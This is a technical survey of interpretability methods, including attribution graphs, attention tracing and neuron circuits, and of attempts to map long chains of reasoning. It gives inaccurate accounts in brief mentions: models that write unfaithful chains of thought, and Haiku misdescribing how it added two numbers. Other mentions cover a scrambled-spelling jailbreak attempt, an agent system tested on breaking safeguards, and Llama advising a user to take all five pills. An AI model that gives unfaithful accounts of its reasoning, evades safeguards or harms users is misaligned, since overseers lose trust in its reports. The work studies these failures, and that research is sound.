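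An activation patch doesn't show where the information goes next. Path patching can test this by changing only what one component passes to another. For example, a researcher can give the MLP in layer 20 the Oakland version of one attention head's output while every other component still receives the Dallas version. Each patch tests a single connection, but the number of connections grows with the square of the number of components. Both methods also find only what differs between the prompts. The Dallas and Oakland prompts are both about a capital, so patching between them would miss the parts that represent "capital".

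*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) removed the need for a second prompt. Its method starts at the output and works backwards through a single run, keeping the components that contributed most to each activation. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of how language models handle different languages, used this method alongside path patching. It reports the drawback that information flow routes tend to include more generic components and give larger circuits, where a circuit is the set of parts and connections that produce a behaviour. The routes also connect whole activations, so they can show that something passed from "Dallas" to the final position at a certain layer, but not whether it was "Texas", "city" or both.

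### Building the attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, connected labelled features instead of whole activations. Their method produces a diagram for one prompt, called an attribution graph. Its nodes are mostly active features, and its arrows, or edges, show estimates of how much each node adds to the next. They developed the method on a small research model with 18 layers and also applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

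The first step is to replace every MLP with the features of a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary that imitates what the MLPs compute. This replacement model can run without the original MLPs, but errors in early layers accumulate as later layers build on them.

They then run the original model on a chosen prompt and record the heads' attention weights, or attention patterns, and the numbers by which the normalisation steps divide. They hold both fixed at these values. If these values could vary, making "Texas" stronger might change where a head attends or rescale every other feature, and nobody could assign "Texas" a definite contribution. With both fixed, doubling the strength of "Texas" exactly doubles what it adds directly to each later feature.

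The transcoder's outputs still differ from the real MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues add the difference back at each layer and position, so the final scores match the original model's exactly. They call the result the local replacement model because the corrections and attention patterns apply only to this prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the local replacement model reaches the answer in the same way as the original.

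Each correction becomes an error node in the graph. An error node can have edges to later nodes, but it has no incoming edges and no label, because the method doesn't explain where the missing part came from or what it represents. The remaining nodes are the prompt tokens, where the graph starts, and the most likely output tokens, where it ends.

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is the source's activation multiplied by an effective weight:

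- edge from s to t = a_s × w_{s→t}
- w_{s→t} = the sum of d_{s→ℓ}ᵀ J_{ℓ→t} e_t over the layers ℓ between s and t

Here d_{s→ℓ} is the direction that the source writes to the output of layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that triggers the target. J_{ℓ→t} is the fixed map between the two places, including anything the attention heads copy from one position to another. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. The only non-linear step left is the threshold that determines whether the feature is on.

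### A small graph with invented numbers

The following graph is a simplified version of the Dallas prompt. All of its numbers are invented. Each token and error node has a strength of 1.

| From | Strength | Effective weight | To | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token "Dallas" | 1 | 3 | "Texas" | 3 |
| Error node A | 1 | 1 | "Texas" | 1 |
| Token "capital" | 1 | 2 | "say a capital" | 2 |
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | Output "Austin" | 2 |
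| "say a capital" | 2 | 0.75 | Output "Austin" | 1.5 |
| Token "Dallas" | 1 | 0.5 | Output "Austin" | 0.5 |
| Error node B | 1 | 1 | Output "Austin" | 1 |

"Texas" receives 3 from "Dallas" and 1 from an error node. Its total of 4 is above its threshold, so it is active at strength 4 and adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the score for "Austin". The other edges add 3, which gives "Austin" a score of 5.

The graph also predicts the effect of removing the token "Dallas". The input to "Texas" falls from 4 to 1. If that is still above the threshold, "Texas" adds 0.5 to "Austin" instead of 2. The direct edge from "Dallas" disappears too, and the score for "Austin" falls from 5 to 3.

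To measure each node's total influence, Ameisen and colleagues convert the edges into shares of each target's input. "Austin" gets 40% of its input from "Texas", 30% from "say a capital", 10% directly from "Dallas" and 20% from an error node. "Texas" gets 75% of its input from "Dallas", so the total influence of "Dallas" on the answer is 10% + 40% × 75% = 40%. The token "capital" contributes 30% through "say a capital", and error nodes contribute the remaining 30%, with 20% direct and 10% through "Texas".

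A real graph has too many routes to add up by hand. If A is a matrix that holds the shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source, the total influences are:

- B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A covers direct edges, A² covers routes with two edges, and so on. The calculation usually ignores the signs of the edges, so a node that strongly suppresses the answer counts as influential too.

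Two scores measure how much the error nodes leave unexplained. The replacement score is the share of influence that comes from the prompt's tokens, here 70%. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. In the invented graph, "Austin" has a share of 80% and a weight of 1, "Texas" has 75% and 0.4, and "say a capital" has 100% and 0.3. The completeness score is therefore (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3)/1.7, or about 82%.

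### Pruning and grouping

Around a hundred features are active at each token position in the 18-layer model, and a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges that least influence the answer. On one prompt that called for an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87 for completeness, with removed nodes counted as errors. The default setting kept 55 nodes, which gave a score of 0.70. Keeping only 27 lowered it to 0.58, so a graph small enough to read quickly can leave out a lot.

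Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers then group features by hand. In a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", which the model abbreviated correctly, three features were active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different contexts and with different capitalisation, but all that mattered here was its first letter, so the researchers treated them as one unit. They also tried to automate the grouping, but no single method could produce all the groups they needed. The neat boxes in a published diagram therefore depend partly on someone's judgement about which differences matter. (Tools such as *ADAG* now automate this step, which becomes more important for longer pieces of reasoning.)

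### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues built for the real Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both feed a group labelled "say Austin", which promotes the answer. "Texas", "say a capital" and, as a shortcut, "Dallas" also have direct edges to the output.

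These labels simplify the individual features. One of the "Texas" features responds to law and government in Texas, although this prompt has nothing to do with law. Another feature, in a late layer, is active when "Austin" is likely to come next, but it makes the model less likely to produce that word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features of this kind regulate the model's confidence, but don't know why such features are so common.

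The researchers tested the graph on the original model by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its usual strength. The other groups responded much as the graph predicted. The answers also changed in ways that fit the labels: suppressing the "Dallas" group made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the "say a capital" group made it give words that weren't capitals.

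In a more demanding test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found by building a second graph for the Oakland prompt. The answer changed to "Sacramento". Damaging almost any important part of the network might make it lose the right answer, but very few changes would produce this particular wrong one.

Some of the internal measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researchers edit it over a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs at their edited values until the range ends. Within that range, the edit's direct effects on other features must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. For similar experiments in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges and reported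 the one with the largest effect, so the reported effects may be somewhat inflated.

For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found two parallel routes in the 18-layer model rather than a chain. The words "plays" and "sport" promoted sports in general, while features for Michael Jordan promoted basketball. Ablating either route greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had much less effect on the other route. In the Dallas case, by contrast, suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas", as we would expect if "Dallas" came before "Texas" in a chain.

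### Rhymes

For the rhyming couplet described earlier, the graph for "rabbit" led back to the "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated these two, which in turn promoted "rabbit" at the end of the next line. This surprised Lindsey and colleagues, who had expected Haiku to write most of the second line before choosing a rhyme.

The graph for an earlier word, the "like" in "like a starving rabbit", contained the same planning features. They activated features for comparisons, which promoted "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose a different transition that suited "habit". The planned word therefore affected the words leading up to the end of the line as well as the last word.

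Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem about moonlight, the second line originally ended in "night", but with "green" injected, the model wrote about a green meadow. This is better evidence of planning than a changed last word alone would be, because the model wrote a new line that led naturally to the injected word.

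### Addition

Researchers can check labels much more thoroughly for addition. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could record each feature's activity on all of them. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", they found that Haiku worked out the approximate size and the last digit of the answer separately. One route combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another combined a final 6 with a final 9 to get a sum ending in 5, and together the two routes gave 95.

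The 6-and-9 feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The network needs such entries for particular pairs of numbers before it can represent their sum, because a feature can only add up its inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Suppose a single feature had to detect every sum equal to 5, using only separate inputs for the two numbers being added. It would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 together use the same four inputs, so their combined total is the same. At least one of these wrong sums must therefore also exceed the threshold.

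Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last digit but left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model output 98, which would fit adding 9 to 9. The same explanation doesn't fit the result of suppressing the features for a final 9, which was 91, because adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. The experiment supports the separation into two routes more than it supports any exact account of what the damaged route computes.

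The 6-and-9 feature was also active in text that contained no visible sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Counting from 1959, volume 36 falls in 1995. Replacing the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998, as the new feature's label implies.

Even so, these labels were easy to get wrong. From text examples alone, Ameisen and colleagues mistook a 6-and-9 feature for one that represented any sum ending in 5. They corrected the label only after testing the feature on the full set of sums, and most subjects have no such complete set. Haiku's own explanation didn't help either. When it was asked how it got 95, its answer described adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the graph for that conversation contained the same features as the graph for the shorter prompt.

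### How much of the computation the graphs capture

Without error corrections, the replacement model built from the 18-layer model's largest transcoder, which has 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy cases that would have raised the score. They report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku's transcoder, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model's. The Dallas graph comes from Haiku, so it is based on a less accurate imitation than the one that scored 50%.

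Error nodes also account for much of the influence in the graphs. In an example that the researchers present as representative, the graph from the 10-million-feature transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the answer came from error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, the replacement score was 0.37, although the completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78.

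Longer routes explain at least part of this gap. On another prompt, the average route had 2.3 edges with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, then 0.8^2.3, or 60%, of the influence traces back to the prompt in the first case and 0.8^3.7, or 44%, in the second. However, the shorter routes can hide a series of steps that the original model performs.

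Errors can make a graph useless on unusual text. When someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This seriously limits the method's use for studying attempts to evade a model's safeguards.

The graphs also leave out features that are off, even when it matters that they are off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that familiar names switch off. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know what switched those features off, but an ordinary graph doesn't include them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", a method that again requires a well-chosen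 pair of prompts.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate informally, without having measured a success rate, that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. They say that when a graph is readable, a trained researcher can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, but testing it takes longer.

### Finding out why a head attended there

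Freezing the attention patterns makes the edges easy to calculate, but leaves the patterns themselves unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer. The edge shows which word the model copied, but not why it chose that word over the others.

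The problem is worse for a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but it omits the important step of how the model selected the option containing 1945. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention fixed in their experiments, so their edits couldn't have revealed a mechanism that worked by changing where heads attend.

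Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by splitting up the attention scores, which softmax later turns into attention weights. Before softmax, the score a head gives to one position when reading from another depends on both activations:

- score = x_qᵀ W x_k

Here x_q is the activation at the position that is reading, x_k is the activation at the position it may read from, and W is a matrix specific to the head. Writing each activation as a sum of sparse autoencoder features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for offsets and errors:

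- contribution of features i and j = a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W v_j)

The numbers a_i and a_j are the features' strengths, and v_i and v_j are their directions. If a feature at the reading position has strength 2, a feature at the other position has strength 3, and the part in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. A researcher can rank the pairs by the size of their contributions and read their labels. With a hundred active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every head.

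The researcher also needs to know which heads carried a given edge. Between adjacent layers, the contribution of head h is:

- contribution of h = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h

The head reads with the matrix V_h and writes with the matrix O_h, and attention_h is the weight it gives to the source's position. This only works one layer at a time, because information can pass through several heads in a row. With 64 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, three layers alone allow 65³, or about 275,000, possible sequences. Kamath and colleagues therefore use features from sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that no edge passes through more than one layer of heads. The drawback is that the MLP steps, which were linear with transcoders, no longer are, and their edges may be less readable or hold only close to the original prompt.

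The method showed two stages in how the model repeated "Sally" in the "Aunt Sally" text. At "Sally", attention heads that attend to titles before names copied information from "Aunt", which produced a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads, which attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, copied "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the score calculation, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

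They had to edit between 3% and 10% of all heads to get this result. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending, because they needed fewer than half as many edits when they held the other heads' attention fixed. In ablation experiments generally, a head may matter even if removing it changes little, because another head may take over.

For the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to "correct answer" features on the option containing 1945. Moving those features to another option changed which letter the model gave. The method therefore traced the choice of letter back to these features, but error nodes hid much of how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

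Kamath and colleagues also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and whether it is red. Some heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour matched, and others did so when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear sign of this. Haiku appears able to check an answer without first computing it, at least in these cases.

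The method explains attention scores better than attention weights, because softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of all the others. If a pair of features adds 3 to the score of "Sally" and other pairs add 3 to the score of every other position, the head's attention doesn't change. Researchers can inspect the scores at the other positions, but they still have to find the important ones by hand. Kamath and colleagues also left open how word order affects which position the head attends to, which would matter if the text mentioned two aunts.

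### Tracing through neurons

This kind of tracing can also be done without transcoders. Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, used the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B as nodes. These neurons are part of the original model, so there is no reconstruction error and no need for error nodes.

Their method, RelP, multiplies each neuron's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that neuron. It calculates the slopes using nearly the same rules as the R-lens, so it still relies on an approximation. It freezes attention patterns too, so these graphs also don't show why a head attended where it did.

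They first tested it on subject–verb agreement, using pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", which should lead to "are" and "is". To measure whether a set of neurons was enough, they set all the other neurons to their average activations. Their score, which they call faithfulness, is:

- faithfulness = (result with only the circuit − result with every neuron averaged) / (result with the full model − result with every neuron averaged)

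The first test measures the correct verb's lead over the wrong one. If the lead is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron replaced by its average and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, the score is 0.9. A second test replaces only the circuit's neurons with their averages, which should leave almost no lead if the circuit is good. A circuit of about 200 neurons did nearly perfectly on both tests. RelP needed one backward pass, while the older method of integrated gradients used ten and gave worse results in almost every setting.

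Arora and colleagues also explain why neurons looked unsuitable in earlier comparisons. Those comparisons used the numbers in an MLP's output, which are coordinates of the residual stream, and there is no reason to expect each coordinate to carry a separate meaning. Circuits made from neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made from those outputs. But the test used subject-verb agreement, which is a simple task, and didn't involve the neurons' labels.

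They therefore went on to the state-capital questions. For the Dallas question, the method found 257 important neurons in the version of Llama trained to follow instructions. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups that matched those from Haiku. The match is striking because both the model and the units were different, but the researchers knew the earlier result when they picked the neurons. Some labels were also only loosely related to their groups. For example, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston.

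Steering gave better evidence. Changing the strength of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in line with their labels, while the group labelled "state" had no such effect. Suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 questions of this kind, changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

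Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders gave better graphs than neurons, but they selected neurons by activation, switching off those below a threshold. Arora and colleagues instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the output. A weakly active neuron can still have a large effect on the output, so the earlier result doesn't show that transcoders would beat neurons selected this way. The main remaining problem, which Arora and colleagues acknowledge, is that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

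### Open tools

In May 2025, Anthropic released a library for building attribution graphs on open models. Anyone can also generate the graphs on Neuronpedia's website. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), users can change the strength of features and see how the output changes. The initial examples used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, both far smaller than Haiku's successors.

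The Gemma graphs at first used a separate transcoder for each layer. By November 2025, a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B was also public, with about 2.5 million features across 26 layers. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used it through Neuronpedia. Those graphs still kept attention frozen. When Kamath and colleagues published their method for attention, they encouraged others to add it to the public library.

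In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin studied which features tend to be active together in the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They used 16,384 transcoder features per layer from Gemma Scope 2. This differs from tracing an answer, but the same features could serve as nodes in attribution graphs.

For a model without a public dictionary, the code that Arora and colleagues released is a more practical starting point. It requires access to the model's weights, but not training or storing a transcoder. A researcher could use it to find the neurons that matter for an answer and steer them to test the result, as in the Dallas case. Explaining why heads attended to particular tokens would still require a separate analysis.

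## Following reasoning over many words

The Dallas graph explains one token, but a model that reasons in writing may produce thousands before it answers. For *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues collected 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

### How the graph grows with length

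Suppose a hundred features are active at each position, roughly as in the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*. An arrow can run from any feature to any other in a later layer, at the same position or a later one. Two positions have 10,000 pairs of features between them. In about half of these pairs, the feature at the later position is also in a later layer, so each pair of positions allows about 5,000 arrows.

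| Tokens | Active features | Possible arrows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,000 | 2.3 million |
| 300 | 30,000 | 226 million |
| 4,208 | 420,800 | 44 billion |

Text that is ten times as long contains ten times as many features, but a hundred times as many arrows are possible between them. *circuit-tracer*, the open library for drawing these graphs, computes the direct effect of each active feature on every other one, which is impractical at this length unless the number of features is limited. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used a separate graph for each reasoning step and limited each graph to 4,096 features. With a hundred features per token, a graph would reach that limit at 41 tokens.

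Researchers also have to join the graphs for successive tokens. Each token the model writes is the output of one pass through the network and an input to the next. An attribution graph ends at the scores, before a random draw picks the token. It might explain why "Wait" had a probability of 30%, but not why the draw picked "Wait" instead of "So", and everything the model writes afterwards may depend on that choice.

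Information can also move forward without appearing in the text, because attention heads at later positions read the activations at earlier ones. If the model represents "Texas" while writing one sentence, it can use "Texas" ten sentences later without having written the word. A complete map would need to include this route as well as the written text.

### Which sentences matter

One way to make the map smaller is to use larger units. Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences, which often coincide with steps of reasoning, and measured how much each one affects the final answer. They had the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence S and 100 times from just after it. In the first set, the model usually writes something else in place of S. They discarded the continuations in which the replacement meant much the same as S, and compared the answers:

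- importance of S = D_KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after S)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the model answers "19" in 30% of continuations when it writes something other than S, and in 90% when it writes S, and answers "20" in the rest. The importance of S is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03.

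Sentences that set out a plan, or that express doubt and backtrack, were consistently more important than sentences that recall facts or calculate. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, ranks calculations as most important. But the model's choice of plan may already have made a calculation inevitable, and the older method doesn't count that effect when it measures the plan's importance.

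One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A base-16 digit normally takes four binary digits, so the model's reasoning initially headed towards 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. In sentence 13 the model set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer rose sharply. Making the model answer immediately at that point did not reveal the change, because it had not yet done the conversion.

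Resampling requires only the ability to restart the model partway through its text, so it works without access to the weights. But it takes a lot of computation, because a solution of average length needs about 14,400 continuations, or some 30 million tokens if the continuations are the usual length.

Resampling measures the total effect of a sentence, including its effects through later sentences. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues kept the text fixed, stopped every attention head from attending to one sentence, and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. In the binary problem, this linked sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck its answer of 20, to sentence 43, which notes the conflict with 19, and to sentence 66, which explains the mistake.

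The two methods agree only loosely. Their results were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The correlation is still too weak for one method to confirm a particular link found by the other. Blocking attention also puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. If two sentences contain the same fact, blocking either one may change little, even if the fact is essential.

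They also found attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, again mostly those expressing plans, doubts or checks. Switching off these "receiver heads" reduced accuracy more than switching off randomly chosen heads. However, a sentence's position also affects how much attention it gets, so this evidence is harder to interpret.

Others have used the sentence categories to study how an instruction changes a model's reasoning. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) gave models problems with premises that contradict common knowledge. At first, sentences that recalled facts or managed uncertainty were the most influential. When the prompt told the models to begin by acknowledging that the premises were counterfactual, planning and calculation sentences became more influential, and accuracy rose. The paper suggests that the models' knowledge had distracted them. The sentence map fits that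 explanation but doesn't test it, because it contains none of the models' internal representations.

### Passing influence through the written steps

The usual way to find which parts of the prompt an answer came from is to score each prompt sentence's direct influence on the answer, ignoring whatever the model wrote in between. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduced CAGE, a method that traces influence through the intermediate text.

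For example, a prompt might have three sentences: Ann has 3 boxes, each box holds 4 pens, and she gives away 2 pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". If the first written step gets half of its influence from each of the first two prompt sentences, and the second gets 60% from the first step and 40% from the third prompt sentence, counting only direct influence would credit the answer entirely to the third sentence. CAGE multiplies the shares along each route, which gives the first two sentences 60% × 50% = 30% each and the third 40%. For longer texts, it uses the same sum over routes as the graph for a single token, but the nodes are tokens or sentences instead of features.

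Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models, using five existing ways to score direct influence. On school mathematics problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they measured the proportion of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%, but the best score was only 0.635 out of 1. The measure may favour CAGE because it rewards evenly spread credit, and passing influence through several steps tends to spread credit more evenly. The padding was also easy to recognise, because it consisted of the words "Unrelated sentence."

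A deletion test gives better evidence. It removes the prompt sentences that an explanation ranks highest, which should quickly make the original output less likely if the explanation is right. CAGE won all 40 of these comparisons on the mathematics problems and all 40 that the paper's main text reports for two other datasets. The average gains were smaller, though, at 16% and 11%.

CAGE sets negative influences to zero, because passing them along the graph makes the totals unstable. A sentence that counts against the eventual answer therefore seems to have no influence on it. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction of how influence spreads through the text, and don't claim that it describes the model's internal computation.

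Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, kept more of the model's internals in their graphs. They studied models answering questions from retrieved documents, and built each graph by tracing features with transcoders and then merging all the features at each token position. For each of three datasets, they compared 500 graphs of correct answers from Llama 3 8B with 500 of incorrect ones. The graphs of correct answers had longer routes and spread influence over more tokens, while wrong answers depended more on early layers and on a few dominant tokens. Qwen 3 8B gave similar results. The shape of a graph can therefore help predict an error, but harder questions might produce both the errors and the different shapes.

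### Comparing written steps with internal ones

A chain of thought is unfaithful when it doesn't match the computation that produced the answer. For example, a model may settle on an answer first and then write reasons for it. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by building two graphs of the same text and measuring how much they differ.

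Tracing every token would take too much computation, so they choose a few from each sentence. They skip tokens the model was nearly certain of, replace each remaining token with an alternative, let the model finish the sentence, and measure how much the sentence and the predictions after it change. They use the most influential tokens to build a small attribution graph for the sentence, which a neural network compresses into a list of numbers. These lists are the nodes of the internal graph. The nodes of the external graph are the model's average activations on each sentence at layer 15. In both graphs, arrows connect each sentence to the next and to later ones with similar contents. The score is a distance between the two graphs, and a high score counts as a sign of unfaithfulness.

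They tested the method on reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B in four subjects, using texts that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful.

| Accuracy | Logic | Factual questions | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level circuits | 69.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| Language model judging the text | 52.9% | 61.1% | 73.7% | 70.2% |
| Full graph for each step | out of memory | 68.0% | 63.0% | out of memory |

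Tracing only selected tokens reduced peak memory by about half compared with full tracing, and cut the number of traced tokens by almost two thirds. Detectors trained on one subject sometimes worked well on another, but mostly transferred poorly to or from mathematics.

Despite its name, the external graph also consists of activations, so the method compares two summaries of the model's internal state, one of which follows the displayed sentences more closely. Its networks learn from human labels which differences should count. People assigned those labels by applying criteria to observable signs, without an independent record of what the model computed. The results show that circuit information helps to reproduce human judgements of faithfulness, but they don't show what the model did instead of the reasoning it wrote.

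### Automating the reading

Even a small graph takes a person an hour or two to read, so researchers have begun to hand this work to language models. *ADAG* automates the whole process for graphs made of MLP neurons. It describes each neuron with an attribution profile, which has two parts. For a neuron with activation m, prompt tokens with embeddings xᵢ and candidate output tokens with scores sⱼ, these are:

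- input part: xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ for each prompt token i
- output part: m × ∂sⱼ/∂m for each candidate token j

The first part estimates how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second estimates how much the neuron contributed to each possible output. Using the whole prompt matters more as texts get longer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

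The method then groups neurons whose profiles are similar. For each prompt, it takes the harmonic mean of two neurons' input similarity and output similarity, which is low unless both are high. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Language models then describe each group and score each description by how well it predicts the profile, much as they do for single units.

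The first test used questions about state capitals, including the Dallas one, for which Arora and colleagues had already sorted neurons into groups by hand. Descriptions by language models scored about as well as an expert's for inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and better for outputs (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison favours the models, because each of their scores is the best of 20 attempts. When *ADAG* also chose the groups, switching off the one for the first token of a capital city changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas", which then had a probability of 93.4%. Switching off a group for Dallas and Texas reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%.

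The second test was a case that nobody had worked out beforehand. A user in a hurry tells Llama 3.1 8B that it has been giving ridiculous advice, and that he has five pills left and can't remember which to take next. The model sometimes recommends taking all five. *ADAG* traced 150 variants of this prompt, sorted the neurons into 20 groups, and tested each group by switching it off or doubling its activations in the original prompt. Without any change, 28% of 50 replies were harmful. (The study that discovered the prompt reported 5.5%, using a different judge.)

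| Label of the group | Neurons | Harmful replies when off | Harmful replies when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |

The first two groups are a success because they respond to the words "pills" and "ridiculous" and change the model's behaviour in opposite directions, as their contributions across the prompt variants suggested. But with the first group off, 21% of replies were incoherent, compared with 5% normally.

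Switching off the last group, "medication safety deflection", eliminated harmful replies. An auditor would have predicted the opposite from the group's label and from the variants, where a stronger contribution from the group went with fewer harmful replies. *ADAG* traced only from the last token before the reply, so its graphs don't explain how the model got from there to its advice about the pills many tokens later.

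A much simpler method also works on short prompts. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave GPT-5 mini written descriptions of the features in graphs from Gemma 2 2B and asked it to group them. On 100 questions about capitals, it found a group for the unwritten state or country in 97. People checked the other three graphs and found that GPT-5 mini had missed the relevant features in two and that the third contained none. Strengthening or suppressing these groups changed the probability of the right answer as expected. However, GPT-5 mini had seen the questions, so it could work out which state or country to look for, which it couldn't do if the reasoning were unfamiliar.

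The method cost about 5 cents for a graph of 40–80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585. At those prices, annotating a separate graph for each token of a 4,208-token solution would cost between $210 and $2,500, even if the graphs stayed that small. Patel and colleagues instead used the method to search for interesting cases. They annotated 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia sentences, had a stronger model rate them, and read the top ten, two of which were interesting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active before the model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River".

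Agents can also explore a graph in response to a question. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) built a system of several agents that follow arrows from feature to feature and can steer features to test an idea. They tested it on three tasks: finding irrelevant features that a probe depends on, getting models to reveal a word they had learned to hide, and breaking a model's safeguards. It matched or beat specialised methods that don't use the graph. Where it only matched them, the graph may not have added much.

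None of this has yet produced a readable map of a long solution. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a co-author reports low confidence that the method generalises to long chains of thought.

### What merging loses

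Merging nodes can make a graph show routes that don't exist in the model. Suppose "Dallas" activates one Texas feature, and a different Texas feature promotes "Austin", with no connection between the two features. A graph that merges them shows a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin, although no information takes that route. Suppressing "Dallas" would expose the mistake, because the feature that promotes "Austin" wouldn't respond.

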